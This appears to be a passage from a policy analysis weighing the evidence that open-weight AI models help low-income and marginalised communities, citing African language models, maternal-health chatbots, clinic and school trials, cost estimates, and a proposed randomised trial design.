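| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $640 |

The cheapest model in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed, so a customer who would be satisfied with it saves no money by choosing either open-weight model. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six, and Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

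Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to answer some questions. OLMo and BLOOM came with their training data, but none of the eight model families in the CSET study did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, so a company can build a product on it without asking Z.AI. A licence that forbids commercial use would deter law-abiding companies but not criminals, so it would remove part of the benefit of a release and hardly any of the harm.

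## Evidence on low-income and marginalised communities

Advocates often argue that open weights most benefit people whom commercial AI serves worst because they are poor, lack a good internet connection or speak a language with few paying customers. When NTIA advised against restricting open weights in July 2024, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the decision. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he said there was not yet enough evidence of novel risks to justify restrictions, but there was "much clearer evidence of benefits". His list of five benefits included "the availability of AI to historically marginalized communities".

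Benefits to low-income and marginalised communities count in favour of open weights only if a release helps these communities more than the closed services they could use instead. It might, because open models can cost less, work without the internet, be trained on a local language, keep private data on site, and be checked for bias by outsiders. But a free closed chatbot removes most of the saving for a school that is already online, and a clinic can remove part of the privacy risk by stripping names from its records before sending them out.

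In 2024, NTIA gave reasons to expect open weights to benefit these communities but did not measure the benefits. On bias, it cited commenters who valued outside scrutiny and the long history of collaborative testing among civil rights groups. Several projects have since published enough detail to check the claim.

### A small model for five African languages

The South African company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM in 2024. The model has 0.4 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as gpt-oss-20b. The company trained it from scratch on isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, which have about 364 million speakers, along with some English and French. Lelapa AI's paper *InkubaLM* reports that the model can run on a laptop and that it beat all but one of the other open models tested at judging the sentiment of a text. The company did not compare it with a closed model.

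In an outside test, however, InkubaLM did no better than random guessing. The test, *AfriXNLI*, asks a model to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), a study of how to adapt models to African languages, reports that InkubaLM averaged 32.9% across those languages, while guessing would score about 33%. Lelapa AI recommends fine-tuning the model before using it, so it can probably do better than this. The company also reported that InkubaLM beat the much larger Llama 3 8B on AfriXNLI, but this is weak evidence of skill because InkubaLM may have been guessing.

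In 2025, Lelapa AI and the data-science platform Zindi ran a contest to shrink the model. Zindi scored entries on their size and how well they handled Swahili and Hausa. *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* (Shikwambane, 2025) reports that more than 490 people from 61 countries took part. The organisers announced a 75% reduction in size with no loss of performance. All five finalists were African. Yvan Carré of Cameroon won by storing the weights less precisely and training a smaller model to copy the larger one, among other methods. Stefan Strydom of South Africa came second by trimming the vocabulary and removing layers, which left 40 million weights, a tenth of the original number.

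This contest could not have used a closed model, because the contestants had to change the weights. It is good evidence that open weights let African engineers do work on that model that they otherwise could not have done. There is much less evidence that anyone else has benefited. Shikwambane suggests that farmers, students and clinics could use compact models of this kind, but describes InkubaLM as a foundation for other work, not production-ready software. ICTworks' *Rethinking Open Source in the Age of Foundational AI Models* (2025) calls the compression a turning point for offline AI in Africa, but gives no figures for its use.

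### Advice for mothers in Kenya and Nigeria

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a free service that sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions in English or Swahili. In 2024 Jacaranda completed a Swahili version of Meta's Llama for the service, with money from Google's foundation and from IDRC, a Canadian development funder. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Jacaranda trained the model on more than a million health questions and answers, and the model can now respond to 70% of the 10,000 to 12,000 questions that arrive each day. The Agency Fund reports that nurses take over when a message suggests a risk.

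Jacaranda's users are clearly the people the claim is about. Context, a news site, describes the service as one for low-income Swahili-speaking mothers, and it works on even the most basic phones. But Jacaranda runs its systems in Amazon's cloud, and the women reach the model by text message, so a closed model could technically have done the same job. Having the weights let Jacaranda retrain the model freely and choose where to run it. This may have improved the model's Swahili or lowered Jacaranda's costs, but the number of questions answered isn't evidence of either.

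*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of PROMPTS that followed 6,139 women from 40 health facilities, half of which invited women to join the service. Women at the facilities that sent invitations scored slightly higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of care after birth. The differences were 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, and a rise of 0.08 would move an average woman past about 3% of the others. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. It relied on the women's own reports and was too small to detect changes in health.

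Open weights did not contribute to this gain, because the trial ended in August 2022, before Jacaranda had a large language model. Simpler software sorted the messages and sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases. The Llama version should be compared with that earlier helpdesk, but nobody has published a trial comparing the two.

The Nigerian organisation HelpMum offers a closer look at what fine-tuning does. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, describe two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on maternal health and one on vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 100 questions in each field from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them, and flagged any serious problems:

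| | Maternal health: original | Maternal health: fine-tuned | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong for the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Using the same method and base model, the same team improved advice on maternal health but made advice on vaccination worse. About two thirds of the safety concerns with the vaccination model were about keeping vaccines cold, and a doctor noted that it gave poor advice on how long a mixed vaccine lasts in a power cut. The most likely explanation is the training data. A doctor wrote or checked about 32% of the 36,000 maternal examples. No doctor wrote or checked any of the 9,000 vaccination examples, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated about 89% of them from web pages.

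HelpMum could not have changed a closed model this freely, though a closed provider's fine-tuning service might have been enough. Ajibade and colleagues did not test whether an unmodified closed model would have beaten both versions. They also used closed models in the study itself, with GPT-4o generating much of the training data and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generating the test questions. The study involved no patients, and both doctors worked for HelpMum, though the blind ratings reduce the concern about bias.

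### India, Zanzibar and small laboratories

*MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant for a WhatsApp service in India that works in English, Hindi and Assamese. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with the company Nivi and two Indian health organisations. Questions to the service are often short and vague and mix languages, and women may leave out their symptoms or how far along their pregnancy is. The developers therefore designed the assistant to avoid diagnosis and to send women with worrying symptoms for care. They tested it on 781 stored questions, which can measure the quality of its answers but not what women do with them. WhatsApp needs an internet connection, so this design would work with either an open-weight or a closed model. Whether an open-weight model did better would depend mainly on how well it handled Assamese.

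*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant that lets nurses and midwives in Zanzibar look up medical guidance. Its model runs on the device and composes answers from stored documents, so the weights must be on the device too. Closed online services are a much poorer substitute here. The case for open weights is strongest for this use, provided that the small model gives safe answers.

An earlier study, *Laboratory-Scale AI* (Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024), found that carefully selected open-weight models could compete with ChatGPT, a closed model, at institutions with few resources. Both kinds of model have improved enormously since then, so the finding is now mostly of historical interest. Later comparisons also find open-weight models competitive in general ability, though a few months behind, but the best of them have grown too large to run on a small laboratory's own machines. In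 the cancer-treatment test described earlier, the closed model did better and the open one was much cheaper, so a poorly funded hospital might reasonably choose either. Many poor communities also lack the staff that a small laboratory has to set up and check a model.

### Trials in clinics and schools

The best controlled evidence from poorer countries comes from trials that compared AI with no AI:

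| Trial | Model | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in Kenya, 2025 | GPT-4o (closed) | 9,691 patients | no significant fall in treatment failure |
| English lessons in Nigeria, 2024 | GPT-4 through Microsoft Copilot (closed) | pupils at nine schools | +0.23 standard deviations in English |
| Maths lessons in Sierra Leone, 2026 | Gemini (closed) | 1,763 pupils at 12 schools | +0.258 standard deviations |
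| Maths practice in Ghana, 2023 | unnamed; the tutor now uses Claude (closed) | 477 pupils at 11 schools | +0.36 standard deviations |

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The model read their notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

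The officers with GPT-4o kept better notes and were more likely to record a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed only a fifth of those warnings in full, which may help explain why patients' health did not clearly improve.

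The school trials found larger effects. For scale, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average pupil past about 10% of the others. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Benin City that held a lottery among pupils who wanted to join an after-school programme. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, in which they worked in pairs with a free chatbot while a teacher supervised. The programme also gave them extra hours of English, so the gain reflects the whole programme and not the model alone.

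The same caution applies in Ghana, where pupils spent an hour of study time a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* that these pupils improved by 5.13 points out of 35, compared with 2.12 for the others. They assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. With only 11 schools, a few good teachers could account for some of the difference, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* outlines a plan for a larger trial that should reduce this uncertainty, with 8,100 pupils at 45 schools, assigned by classroom.

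Henkel and colleagues do not name the language model behind Rori, but their budget included fees for an online model. Rising Academies, the school network that created Rori, has since run it on Claude, and Anthropic's *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude* reports its reach. Google announced the Sierra Leone result itself in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Both companies are promoting their own products, though Google registered its trial in advance.

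These trials are evidence that AI can help in poor communities, at least in schools, but not that open weights help, since at least three of the four used closed models. If anything, they strengthen the alternative that a release has to be compared with, because closed models reached these pupils and patients free, for four cents a visit or, in Rori's case, for about $5 per pupil a year.

An open-weight model could probably produce similar gains today, because the best current open models are well ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Open models could very likely teach English in Benin City, but they may well add nothing to what Copilot already did there.

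The trials also covered only places where closed models work. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that had computer labs, and the Kenyan clinics already kept their records in the cloud. The trials left out villages with no internet connection, where a downloaded model should have its biggest advantage. Even within the schools, the gains did not go mainly to the pupils furthest behind. In Nigeria, better-off pupils and those with higher marks gained more, although girls gained more than boys. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who started with stronger maths benefited most.

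### A laptop, a rack of chips and a bill for four cents

A model the size of HelpMum's, with 8 billion weights, takes up four gigabytes if each weight is stored in half a byte, and can run on an ordinary laptop. Suppose the laptop costs $600 and lasts three years, which is about $17 a month. If it draws 50 watts for ten hours a day and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $3 a month. A clinic would pay about $20 a month in total, however many questions it asks. At the Kenyan trial's price of four cents per patient, $20 would cover the use of GPT-4o in 500 consultations. A clinic with more than 500 consultations a month would save money with the laptop, if the small model were good enough.

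Labour costs can easily reverse this. If the clinic also pays a technician $200 a month to keep the model running, it needs 5,500 consultations a month to break even. A network of clinics could share one technician, so open weights suit an organisation like Jacaranda better than a single rural clinic.

At the other extreme, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them in memory would require at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would require more memory still. If each chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), 18 chips would cost $54 an hour, or about $39,000 for a 30-day month. That would pay for GPT-4o's help with about 970,000 consultations. Few charities have that many patients, though a ministry of health might.

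Paying a hosting company for each request is more realistic, but it isn't always cheap. In Taboga's comparison, Kimi K3 cost more than the closed Grok 4.5. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible, and this distinction matters most for low-income buyers.

### Phones, power, skills and languages

Running a model offline avoids the need for a good connection but requires a better device than using one online. According to ICTworks, only a third of people in Africa have reliable internet and 70% rely on entry-level smartphones. These phones cannot run an 8-billion-weight model, but even a phone without internet access can send a text message to one, as Jacaranda's users do every day. Henkel and colleagues cite figures showing that around 90% of West Africans own a mobile phone and live within reach of a 3G signal, but fewer than 20% have a home computer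 and a robust connection. For many of the poorest users, a remote model that answers by text or WhatsApp is therefore more practical than a local one, and the remote model can be open or closed.

The Nigerian pupils lost some session time to power cuts and internet failures. A laptop running the model locally would have worked without the internet and, until its battery ran out, during power cuts. Local models look much more practical where people share one device, as at a clinic or school.

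Communities that have money for hardware also need people who know how to use it. The compression contest showed that Africa has many capable engineers, but even a skilled team can accidentally make a model less safe, as HelpMum did. HelpMum caught the problem because it paid two doctors to check 400 sets of ratings. A smaller group might have put the vaccination model into use without that check. ICTworks argues more broadly that computing power and expertise become new chokepoints once the weights are free.

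Open weights have their strongest technical advantage in language. Anyone can give an open-weight model a second round of general training in a neglected language. Closed services do not offer this, and a company with few Yoruba-speaking customers has little reason to do the work itself. *Lugha-Llama* lists several earlier such efforts, including AfroLlama, which retrained Llama 3 on Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba, Hausa and English.

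Releasing a model's weights does not supply the text that many languages lack. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but projects repeatedly cover the same few because these have the most speakers and the most writing online. AfroBench, a set of 15 tasks in 64 African languages that Lelapa AI helped to build, found a clear gap in performance, which the company attributes to uneven data. Open and closed models may both understand a language poorly if it has little written text. Paying people to record and transcribe such a language would probably help its speakers more than another release of weights, and the recordings could improve closed models too.

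Outsiders can test even a closed model for bias. For example, they can find out how often it fails in Hausa by asking it questions in Hausa. Weights matter when a researcher wants to see why the model fails, repair it, or repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. But the people with the skills to do this are rarely the people affected by the bias.

### Harms to the same groups

Some of the groups that open weights are supposed to help also bear much of the harm. Women and teenagers are the main targets of the fake sexual images that open generators have made easy to produce. A girl in Kisumu might use one open model to study, while a classmate uses another to make fake sexual images of her. NTIA warns that this abuse drives women, including journalists and human rights defenders, out of public life online.

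Open weights can also either reduce or increase discrimination. They let a civil rights group examine a model, but they also let a lender remove the developer's safeguards against bias and use the model to decide on loans with little oversight. NTIA thought more research was needed to tell whether open weights substantially change this risk. Running models locally protects a clinic's records, but it also means that no foreign company can switch off the models in Mali's phone surveillance system, described earlier.

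These harms do not cancel the benefits, partly because they come from different models. Most of the abuse is done with small image generators, which are of no use to a midwife, and a Swahili health model cannot generate fake nudes. A government could in principle welcome one kind of release and oppose the other. But if it claims that open weights in general are good for disadvantaged people, it must count the harm to the schoolgirl as well as the benefit to the midwife.

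### A trial that would measure the added benefit

The missing experiment would compare three groups of clinics, assigned at random:

- clinics with no AI, but with the same new laptops and staff training as the others;
- clinics with a closed model, free to staff, with the sponsor also paying for internet access;
- clinics with an open-weight model that runs on the laptop and that local experts have adapted to the main local language.

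The difference between the last two groups is the added benefit of open weights. Both groups should have the same total budget, including technicians and data charges, and as far as possible the same screen layout, so that staff do not prefer a program for its looks. Researchers could first use a written test to choose the two models. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 real questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and have already used them to compare three closed models with the open DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B.

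Half the clinics in each group should have a reliable connection and half should not, because the result could easily differ between them:

*added benefit = (open model's gain × share of time it works) − (closed model's gain × share of time it works)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closed model raises the share of patients who get correct treatment by 15 percentage points whenever it is available, and the weaker open model raises it by 10. The laptop works 90% of the time everywhere.

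| Clinics | Gain from the closed model | Gain from the open model | Added by open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online 90% of the time | 13.5 points | 9 points | −4.5 points |
| Online 40% of the time | 6 points | 9 points | +3 points |

Openness would matter a good deal in both places, but in opposite directions. A trial that pooled these clinics would therefore show a difference of less than one point, and its researchers might conclude that openness doesn't matter.

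In the Kenyan trial, detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients, because both are so rare in primary care. Correct treatment, as judged by local doctors who don't know which group a patient was in, is a more practical outcome to measure. The researchers should also record dangerous advice, the cost per correctly treated patient, the days on which each system failed, and any patient data that left the clinic. They should report the results separately for women, for the poorest patients and for speakers of smaller languages.

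The trial would still be large, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number spread over many clinics. If each clinic contributes 50 patients and the similarity is moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial would need about 25 clinics per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70%, a more realistic gap between an open and a closed model, would take about 95 clinics per group. Fewer would be needed if every clinic tried each system for a few months, in random order, though staff might apply what they learned from one system to the next.

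The sponsor should stop paying after a year, but the researchers should keep counting the clinics that use each system. A company can end free access to a closed model at any time, while a downloaded model stays on the laptop. But ICTworks points out that open-source projects in the development sector have also collapsed when their grants ran out, and a model that nobody maintains may not be useful for long. The number of clinics still using each system two years later, and still getting safe answers from it, would measure the lasting benefit better than any score from the first month.
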